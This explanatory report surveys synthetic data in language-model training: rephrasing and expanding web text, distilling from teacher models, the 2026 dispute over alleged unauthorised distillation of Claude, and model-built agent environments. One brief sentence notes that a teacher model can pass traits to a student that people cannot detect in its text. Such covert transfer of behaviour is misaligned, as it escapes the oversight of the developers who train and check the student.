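It was hard to tell why the scores were high because, as Maini and colleagues point out, the process was largely undisclosed and a developer who chooses the topics can, even unintentionally, choose those that the tests cover. The scores might therefore reflect the choice of topics as much as the quality of the text. The developers of Phi-4, a 2024 model, argued that synthetic text helps reasoning most when adding more web text no longer helps much. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues,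 2025) reports that the Phi-4 developers also acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

Cosmopedia, an open imitation of the phi data, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by Mixtral, which is larger than most models used for rephrasing. *BeyondWeb* compared Cosmopedia with plain summaries of web pages written by a smaller model. Models trained on half web text and half Cosmopedia scored 47.1%, compared with 46.7% when the summaries replaced Cosmopedia and 45.5% when the models saw the same web text twice. Summarizing existing pages gave about three quarters of the benefit of writing new text.

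### Expanding a small collection

A company's manuals or a specialist library may contain too little text for ordinary pretraining to teach a model much. Corpus expansion turns such a collection into many connected texts. EntiGraph, a 2024 method, has a model list the people, places and ideas in a document and write about how they relate. The new texts state links that the original leaves implicit or mentions only once. *Continually self-improving AI*, Zitong Yang's 2026 Stanford thesis, continues this research and presents expansion as a way to overcome how inefficiently models learn from small specialised collections.

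Simple rephrasing also works here. When Kotha and colleagues trained a Llama model on its own rephrasings, accuracy rose logarithmically with the number of rephrasings, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If going from 10 to 20 versions of a page adds 2 points, the next 2 points require 20 more versions, and the 2 after that require 40 more. Accuracy was still rising after hundreds of versions. The gain on anatomy questions may have been so much smaller because the textbooks covered them only loosely, whereas the other questions were written about the collection itself.

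In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured how much human text such rewriting can replace. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text, plus up to 32 rephrasings of each page by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 32 rephrasings, validation loss (how badly a model predicts text held back from training) fell from 3.55 to 3.41. The researchers would expect about the same drop from 1.48 times as much web text. At the average length they report, the rephrasings total roughly 3.7 billion tokens, but they lowered the loss only about as much as 96 million extra tokens of human text would.

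The gain rose to 1.64 times when the researchers joined all the versions of a page into one long document. This worked best with the original page last, perhaps because recovering full detail from shorter versions is harder than summarising. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting model-written reasoning that leads from one piece to the next raised the gain to 1.80 times. The generator was much larger than the student, so some of these gains may come from distillation, although the researchers argue that distillation doesn't explain all of them.

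### Learning to write one document from another

Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining avoids a stronger teacher. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model isn't directly trained on the connection between, say, a scientific paper and the code that implements it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues turned such connections into training text in three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the pretraining data by comparing numerical summaries of their content.
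2. Take a model already pretrained on that data and train it to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give this model documents from the same data, collect the new documents it writes and pretrain a model on the real and synthetic text together.

The second step increases log P(d₂ | d₁), the log-probability of a document d₂ given a related document d₁. One document can be paired with several others, so the model learns to write varied continuations of a theme. Given a forum thread about coffeehouses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and a promotional article about the city's cafés. A small outside model supplied the numerical summaries, but no outside model wrote any text.

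Every model in the comparison received the same amount of training. In the smallest setting, each model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline repeated 10 billion unique tokens of human text 20 times. The bootstrapped model trained on the same 10 billion tokens 12.5 times and on 75 billion synthetic tokens once. A third model, the oracle, trained on 200 billion unique tokens of human text. The baseline averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. The bootstrapped model scored 2.3 points higher and the oracle 5.5 points higher, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the gain from using 20 times as much unique human text.

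In larger runs with 50 billion unique tokens and 1 trillion training tokens, bootstrapping captured 48% of the oracle's gain with 3 billion parameters and 58% with 6 billion. These percentages are uncertain because the gains were only 0.8 and 1.3 points. In the largest run, bootstrapping also beat the oracle, which was meant to be an upper bound, on two of the six tests, which suggests considerable noise. The oracle also had only 482 billion unique tokens in these runs, less than ten times the baseline's supply.

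Automated checks found factual mistakes in 15.1% of synthetic documents from the smallest setting and 6.5% from the largest, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The student models improved anyway, so text can be useful for pretraining even when it is too unreliable to use as a reference.

### How much synthetic text to use

In the broadest controlled study of mixtures, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text, two kinds of rephrased text and textbook-style chapters, alone and in mixtures, and measured each model's loss on varied English text.

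Pretraining on rephrased text alone was no better than pretraining on web text alone. But in large training runs, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style text alone did notably worse than web text. The best proportion of textbook-style text in a mixture was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

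The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. This figure is rough because the detailed search tested no ratios between 20% and 50%. It may also depend on the web text, since rewriting can improve unfiltered pages more than carefully selected ones. *Rephrasing the Web* used half, and the main *BeyondWeb* comparison used 40%.

One reason to keep human text is that rephrasing removes most of the typos, tags and odd symbols that real pages contain. Maini and colleagues found that, as a result, models trained only on rephrasings became much worse at predicting several kinds of real text.

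The case for using synthetic text instead of repeating human text is stronger when the human text would otherwise repeat many times. In a side experiment, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that training on 200 billion tokens twice was nearly as good as training on 400 billion unique tokens, so synthetic text had little room to improve on repetition in that setting. Each row below compares models of the same size, trained for the same length, but the tests differ between rows.

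| Study | Human text only | Human and synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 55.8% (best pages seen 8 times) | 56.7% (4 of the 8 passes replaced) |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% (20 passes) | 50.0% (12.5 passes plus synthetic text) |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 1 trillion tokens, 6 billion parameters | 58.3% (20 passes) | 59.6% (15 passes plus synthetic text) |

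### Does a better generator write better training text?

Most of the evidence on rephrasing suggests that once the generator is reasonably capable, a stronger one does not write better training data. For rephrasing, this counts against the flywheel that Su and colleagues say their pipeline creates, in which better data trains better models, which then write better data. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better at question-and-answer rephrasing and consistently worse at Wikipedia-style rephrasing. The models trained on this text were small and trained briefly, but Kotha and colleagues also found little benefit from a 70-billion-parameter generator.

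*BeyondWeb* reports that a generator's general ability is a poor guide to how useful its text is for training. Of four rephrasers from different model families, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score, 59.6%, but the student model trained on its text did best. Phi-4 had the highest score, 66.6%, and its student came second. The students' scores differed by only one point, so their ranking may mean little. General ability is likely a poor guide because rephrasing mainly requires fluent reading and writing, which moderately sized models can already do.

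The result may not carry over to methods that draw on the generator's own knowledge. A model writing a textbook without a source can't include facts it never learned. In bootstrapped pretraining, factual errors became less common as the generator grew larger and trained on more data. The 6-billion-parameter model also benefited from twice as much synthetic text as the 3-billion-parameter model. But the student grew along with the generator, so the experiment can't show which caused the change.

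### Could synthetic text replace the web?

Some developers would go further and pretrain mostly on synthetic text. Much of the web is personal blogs, product pages and news, so a designed collection might teach useful skills in far fewer tokens. The best evidence comes from small models. In 2023, the TinyStories project trained very small models from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, and the models learned to write coherent stories. In *Rephrasing the Web*, a model trained only on synthetic text and one trained on an equal mix of real and synthetic text both scored 49.4% on general understanding. The synthetic-only model scored half a point lower on specialised knowledge.

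The main objection is that such models do well on benchmarks but lack breadth. The same paper supports this objection. Question-and-answer rephrasings are good practice for the tidy questions in its tests, but performance suffered when models had to predict messier text. Kang and colleagues' results for textbook-style text also support it, since loss was higher across many kinds of writing. They also found slightly fewer distinct words in synthetic text than in web text, but a smaller vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because web text had the widest vocabulary and still did worse than the mixtures.

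The gains small models get from model-written text may not extend to large models. When Kang and colleagues held the training data at 50 billion tokens and increased model size, the advantage of a mixture with one-third model-written textbooks over plain web text appeared to shrink. They also projected that models trained only on rephrased text would fall behind those trained on web text as size increased.

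## How do stronger models teach weaker ones after pretraining?

A stronger model has more to teach in post-training, where the student learns how to answer, reason and act, though it is hardly better than a weaker one at rephrasing web pages. Lambert argues that models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier. A single teacher may write the prompts, answer them, show its reasoning, compare pairs of answers and grade individual answers.

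### Writing prompts and answers

Self-Instruct, the 2022 method that began with 175 human-written instructions, showed how to produce prompts and answers in bulk. Its teacher and student were both GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but many later projects, including Alpaca, used a stronger teacher:

1. Show the model eight instructions from a pool, six written by people and two by the model, and have it continue the list.
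2. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.
3. Have the model write an input and an output. For classification tasks it chooses the label first, because otherwise it tends to write inputs that nearly all have the same label.
4. Discard instructions worded much like existing ones, and those that a text model can't carry out, such as drawing a graph. Add the rest to the pool and repeat.
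5. Fine-tune the student on the results.

The procedure produced about 52,000 instructions. When the researchers checked 200 of them, 92% described a valid task, but only 54% also had an acceptable input and output. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a 100-point scale of overlap with reference answers. A version that OpenAI trained with human annotations scored 40.8. GPT-3 probably learned mainly to carry out a request instead of just continuing the text, and even examples with wrong answers can teach that.

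For harder problems, a student model learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its final answer. The answer to a competition problem may be one number, but the working can run to thousands of tokens, including false starts and checks, and a student trained on it learns to produce each step. Companies that sell access to reasoning models stopped returning the full working, and Lambert says this pushed developers towards open models, whose full output anyone can record.

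### Comparing and grading answers

A teacher can also supply judgements. According to Lambert, Anthropic's two-stage Constitutional AI method (2022) is the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in training on preferences. People wrote its "constitution", a list of principles covering, for example, whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence.

In the first stage, the model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, then criticises and revises its answer using a principle from the list. Suppose a user asks how to read a flatmate's private messages and the model explains how. The model then points out that this would invade the flatmate's privacy, and rewrites its answer to decline the request and suggest talking to the flatmate. After several rounds with different principles, the developers fine-tune the model on the original prompt and the last revision.

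In the second stage, a feedback model receives a prompt, some principles and two answers labelled A and B. The original method compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B", while newer feedback models write out their reasoning before choosing. These choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In the original work, people still provided the preferences about helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

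Model feedback has become the default because it is much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisier than model preferences but less biased. Models are known to favour their own writing, for example. Some later studies therefore use people for the hardest comparisons and a model for the rest, though no study has established the best division across all subjects.

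Grading against a rubric extends reinforcement learning to tasks that have no single right answer. In one example from Lambert, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition, and the rubric requires exactly five from different cultures and periods and also rewards clear, engaging writing. A supervising model can write such a rubric for each prompt and weight its criteria. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for an essential criterion, 3 for an important one and 1 for an optional one, and subtract 2 for a common mistake. An answer that misses only the important criterion but makes the mistake would score 4 out of 9. A model can also grade its own answers against a rubric and train on the grades.

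### Three ways to distil

The simplest form of distillation uses sampled answers. The teacher answers a prompt s with the tokens u₁, u₂ and so on, and training lowers the student's loss on that answer:

L = −Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | s, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token. This is ordinary fine-tuning. It needs only the teacher's text, which a developer can generate once, filter, store and reuse for many students, even ones from a different model family.

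A sampled answer shows only one of the words the teacher might have chosen. Suppose that after "The sky looked" the teacher gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "dark" 30% and "clear" 20%. If the sample contains "grey", training on it makes the student more certain of "grey", even if the student already gives it 80%. The other two words would appear only in further samples. Distillation from full probabilities uses the teacher's whole distribution q at every position:

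L = −Σⱼ Σₖ q(k | s, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁) log p(k | s, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁)

where k runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the student gives the three words 80%, 10% and 10%, its loss at this position is about 1.26. The lowest possible loss is about 1.03, when the student matches the teacher exactly, so training now makes it less certain of "grey".

Calculating this loss takes about as much computation as ordinary training, apart from running the teacher. Storing the targets is harder, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer comes with 150 million probabilities. The developer also needs access to those probabilities, and the two models have to divide text into the same tokens. Lambert notes that this last requirement helps explain why the technique is used mostly within a laboratory's own family of models.

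Both losses can train the student on text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student has to continue from its own text. One odd choice can lead to text unlike the teacher's, where the student is more likely to make another mistake. By a theorem from imitation learning, the total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length quadruples it. If the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, doubling the length only doubles the bound on the error. Lambert treats this as an analogy, since the theorem counts wrong actions and language models are trained on probabilities.

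On-policy distillation applies this remedy. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives a probability for each token in it without writing an answer of its own. If cₜ stands for the prompt and everything the student has written before token t, the loss is

L = E[Σₜ Σₖ p(k | cₜ) log(p(k | cₜ) / q(k | cₜ))]

where E means the average over the student's own answers. In practice, developers often use only the token aₜ that the student chose and treat the following quantity as its reward:

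Aₜ = log q(aₜ | cₜ) − log p(aₜ | cₜ)

Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54". It gave "54" a probability of 40%, but the teacher gives it 0.1%, so the reward for that token is about −6. If the student gives a token 50% and the teacher gives it 90%, the reward is about +0.6. A verifier that marked the whole solution wrong would not show where the error was.

The loss also changes what the student imitates. Training on the teacher's text penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might generate, while on-policy distillation penalises it for generating text to which the teacher gives a low probability. With on-policy distillation, a small student can therefore settle on one good way of answering, though its answers become less varied. This method requires running the teacher throughout training, because it has to score each new batch of the student's attempts.

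Alibaba's 2025 *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to build the teacher. With 64 tries per problem, the share solved stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. That fits the view that a teacher can help a student solve problems it couldn't solve before, but the difference is one problem out of 30.

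### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave the best-known demonstration of reasoning distillation in January 2025. Its R1 model had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning with verifiers. The company collected about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems with worked solutions, and fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on them without any further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on one of the base models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, for more than 10,000 steps.

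| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 25.6 points lower than the distilled model of the same size, and lower even than the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Distillation still depended on reinforcement learning, because R1 itself came from reinforcement learning on a far larger model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the existing frontier may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

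DeepSeek released the models but not the 800,000 samples. To build a comparable dataset, the open project OpenThoughts ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, teachers and answers. The third version of its dataset has 1.2 million examples, with several answers to many of the questions. After training on it, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Filtering out answers that looked wrong brought no significant gain, which is surprising because self-training depends so much on the verifier. But a strong teacher makes fewer mistakes to begin with, and a wrong solution can still contain useful steps.

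Developers of leading models have since moved towards combining teachers. Lambert describes how separate groups at a company train specialist models in subjects such as mathematics or code, then use on-policy distillation to merge them into one student. His example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. The student can have a wider range of skills than any one of its teachers.

A frontier developer has no stronger model to use as a teacher, but it can give a model extra information and use that model as its own teacher. The software company Cursor trained its 2026 coding model Composer 2.5 this way, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. A judge model checked the student's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained the student to behave without the hint as it had with it. The new information came from the judge and its list of bugs. Lambert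 gives no figure for how much this improved Composer's performance.

### How far can a student go?

Early results were discouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well, the training closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy. They did improve on factual questions when trained on answers to that kind of question.

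R1's students passed tests that style alone can't pass, which seems to contradict this finding. But they had stronger base models, far longer worked solutions and problems with checkable answers. How much a student gains seems to depend heavily on what its base model has already learned. *s1*, a 2025 project led from Stanford, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50%. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so they must mostly have taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned.

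The student also affects which teacher works best. OpenThoughts found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on the reasoning tests. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short solutions or smaller teachers than from the long reasoning of strong teachers. If a solution skips steps or relies on facts the student lacks, the student may learn to imitate the text without being able to apply the reasoning to a new problem.

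A weaker model can also be the better teacher when computing is limited. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, compared Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters as teachers under the same computing budget. The smaller model could write about three times as many solutions, and on a set of competition problems it correctly answered 11% more of the questions at least once. It also reached right answers through wrong reasoning more often. Students still generally did better when trained on its data, and the 27-billion-parameter model itself learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own.

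A student can therefore learn from a weaker teacher, and it can also surpass one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. Using a method that let it disagree with the labels when it was confident, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its teacher but below GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The same approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The student could surpass its teacher because it already understood the tasks and mostly needed the labels to show which one to do. A capable student can also copy the teacher's mistakes if they follow a pattern that is easy to learn.

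Distillation can also make later training more effective. The 2025 project DeepScaleR applied reinforcement learning to the smallest model distilled from R1 and raised its AIME score from about 29% to 43%. A model that already solves some hard problems gives the verifier correct answers to reward, so distillation plausibly contributed to this gain. However, the distillation relied on a teacher hundreds of times larger than the student. A teacher can also pass on traits that people can't detect in the text it generates.

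### The dispute over distillation without permission

Because distillation transfers skills so cheaply, a company can lose part of its lead to competitors that train on its model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using it illicitly. Anthropic alleged in February that the three had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month,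 OpenAI told a House committee in a memo that DeepSeek and others were trying to "free-ride" on its investment. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, after the release of R1.

The alleged scale grew over the summer. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic said in its September report that Alibaba's campaign was the largest it had seen. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives counts for other developers and lists Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax among those accused.

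| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's alleged total is nearly 190 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. But these counts are a poor measure of what a student learned, because one coding task can take many exchanges, a developer may discard most of what it collects, and *s1* needed only 1,000 examples. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude to help build training infrastructure and research model designs, which would speed up a competitor's work without supplying any training data.

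US officials have made the same accusations. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged in July that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says DeepSeek used it to train both V3 and R1, which was built on V3.

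China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral practice, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. US developers do build on Chinese models, as Composer 2.5 does on Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to use. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. DeepSeek answered the earlier charge in 2025, telling the reviewers of its R1 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's pretraining data included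 some web pages containing text from those models.

Independent evidence confirms the practice but not the alleged campaigns. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which The Straits Times published in November 2026. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Both teams described their methods openly and worked on a modest scale. The much larger figures for the alleged campaigns come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check.

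Sources also disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Only the accused companies could settle the question, because it would require training the same model with and without the disputed data.

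The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. US officials also raised the issue that month with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The September advisory urged US developers to improve detection, share information and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

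By mid-October, Washington had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, although Zhipu was already on it (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass H.R. 8283, a bill on distillation (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They recommended, among other things, that the government penalize illicit extraction. The committees had consulted US frontier developers and received classified briefings, so their finding is not fully independent of the original accusations.

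## How do models build the tasks on which agents are trained?

A student model can learn algebra from a teacher's written solutions, but an agent also has to deal with the results of its own actions. Suppose a shop's agent searches for a customer and finds two people with the same name. Its next step should depend on what the search returned, and a record of someone else's session shows only one possible result.

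To practise, an agent needs a task, a world whose state it can change with tools, many attempts, and a check on whether each attempt succeeded. Real services are poorly suited to this because many offer no public interface for software, and because reinforcement learning calls tools many thousands of times. An agent practising at a live returns desk would pay out thousands of refunds. People have built only a few simulated worlds by hand. τ²-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, has three, for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Developers therefore have models write the worlds as well as the tasks.

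### A returns desk, from database to reward

Suppose a developer asks a model to build the returns desk of an online shop. The model writes a database with tables for customers, orders, returns and refunds, and fills it with invented records. In one, Dana Ruiz bought a kettle for £40 and a lamp for £25. The model then writes tools, short programs that read or change the database. One looks up a customer's orders by email address, another opens a return, and another pays a refund. The agent can reach the database only through these tools.

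Next, the model writes a task, "Return the dented kettle from Dana Ruiz's order and refund £40 to her card." This instruction leaves the agent little to work out, so the pipeline hides most of it. Another model plays Dana and starts with "I need to send something back." It has her email address, the item she means and her preference for money over store credit, but reveals each detail only when the agent asks.

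The success test compares the database before and after an attempt. It passes if the only changes are one new return, for the kettle, and one new refund, of £40 to the card. The model also writes a reference solution, a program that can use everything in the database to complete the task. The pipeline keeps the task only if the test fails on the untouched database and passes after the reference solution has run.

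The agent then tries the task eight times, each time with a fresh copy of the database. Suppose it succeeds in two attempts, opens the return but forgets the refund in three, and fails completely in the other three. If a full success earns 1, a partial success 0.1 and a failure 0, the average reward is about 0.29. The partial successes score below that average, so training makes them less likely. If no attempt had fully succeeded, they would have scored above average and training would have reinforced them. Partial credit therefore helps an agent get started on a hard task without reinforcing half-finished work once the agent can do better.

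### Worlds written as code

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open pipeline of this kind, Agent World Model, which uses the reward scheme above. GPT-5 expanded the names of 100 popular websites into 1,000 scenarios and wrote ten tasks for each. It then wrote a database to support those tasks, along with the tools and the tests. When code failed to run, the pipeline gave GPT-5 the error message and let it try again, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Generation cost about $57 per 100 environments.

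The pipeline produced 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, but the researchers could afford to train on only 526 environments and 3,315 tasks. They tested the trained agents on τ²-bench and two other benchmarks. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and MCP-Universe uses real online services, such as maps and financial data. These are the results for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters:

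| Training | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.8% | 26.4% | 6.7% |
| Same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 makes up the tools' responses | 52.5% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 coded environments | 36.8% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| Agent World Model | 65.9% | 33.5% | 11.2% |

Only Agent World Model raised all three scores. EnvScaler did best on τ²-bench but lost 17 points on BFCL. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing tasks from which EnvScaler builds its environments may overlap with τ²-bench. A model with 4 billion parameters got much worse after training on 10 environments, but improved substantially with 100 and further with 526.

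Large developers were building agent tasks this way before 2026. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, an agent collected data for an environment, wrote tools for it and proposed a task with a solution and a test, then made the task harder over several rounds. DeepSeek reported that this process produced 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks. According to the company, reinforcement learning on these tasks improved results on τ²-bench and MCP-Universe, while training on coding and search tasks alone did not. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. Models also played the users and simulated the tools, and a judge model kept the attempts that met each task's rubric.

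Outsiders can't check how much these worlds contributed. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the technical reports for Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2 all describe synthetic data, rather than real-world data, as central to reinforcement learning for agents. None of the developers released the data or described in detail how they made it, so most public evidence comes from much smaller models.

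### Worlds that a model simulates

Writing working code for every world is slow, so some pipelines have a model make up the tools' responses as the agent calls them. Lyu and colleagues produced 15,096 tasks this way. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received a description of a person, such as an engineer debugging a database, and worked out how that person would do a job. It then designed tools for the job, about four per task, and rewrote the instructions to leave out details that only the user would know. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model simulated both the user and the tools.

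A simulated tool can give inconsistent responses. If it returns 3 March as the arrival date of Dana's order in one attempt and 3 January in another, the same action can earn different rewards for reasons the agent can't control. To prevent this, the simulator kept a list of earlier calls and responses for each task and reused a response when an equivalent call came up. The list averaged about 30 entries, short enough to fit in the simulator's prompt.

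A judge model set the rewards using a rubric for each task. If the agent did anything the rubric forbade, its reward was zero. Otherwise, its reward was the average of the share of subgoals it completed and the share of required questions it asked the user. For example, an agent that completed three of four subgoals and asked one of two required questions would earn 0.625.

After this training, which also included about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 42.9% on seven sets of τ²-bench and BFCL tasks. Without it, Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 30.6% and 36.0%. Most of the benefit of the tool-use tasks came from hiding information. On the τ²-bench shop tasks, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.5%, and training on the mathematics and search problems alone raised this to 38.2%. The model scored 35.3%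 when its training included tool-use tasks with full instructions, and 57.2% when those tasks hid details. When the instructions list every step, the agent's attempts are nearly identical, so comparing them teaches it little.

These results show that simulated tools can work, even though they did worse than coded ones in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. The studies used different tasks, rewards and user simulations, so they don't show which approach is better in general. Coded tools are clearly faster, because simulated ones need a model to generate the response to every tool call.

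### Environments, tasks or attempts?

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between building more environments, writing more tasks and letting the agent try each task more often. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. In their terms, a returns desk with different tools is a new environment, a different customer request is a new task, and 16 attempts at Dana's request instead of 8 are more trajectories. They count trajectories as the average number of attempts per combination of task and environment.

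They measured loss as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, then increased one quantity up to 32-fold while holding the other two fixed. The results fit a power law:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the quantity being increased, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. A larger exponent α means that loss falls faster. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code, doubling the number of environments cuts the removable part of the loss, L − L∞, by about 25%. The last two columns of the table come from separate experiments that mixed real and synthetic data.

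| What increases | Exponent α | Cut in removable loss per doubling | Synthetic items per real one at peak performance | Synthetic items per real one when success is 5% below real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Trajectories | 0.11 | 7% | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The exponents had the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject. The quantities also depend on each other, since adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments.

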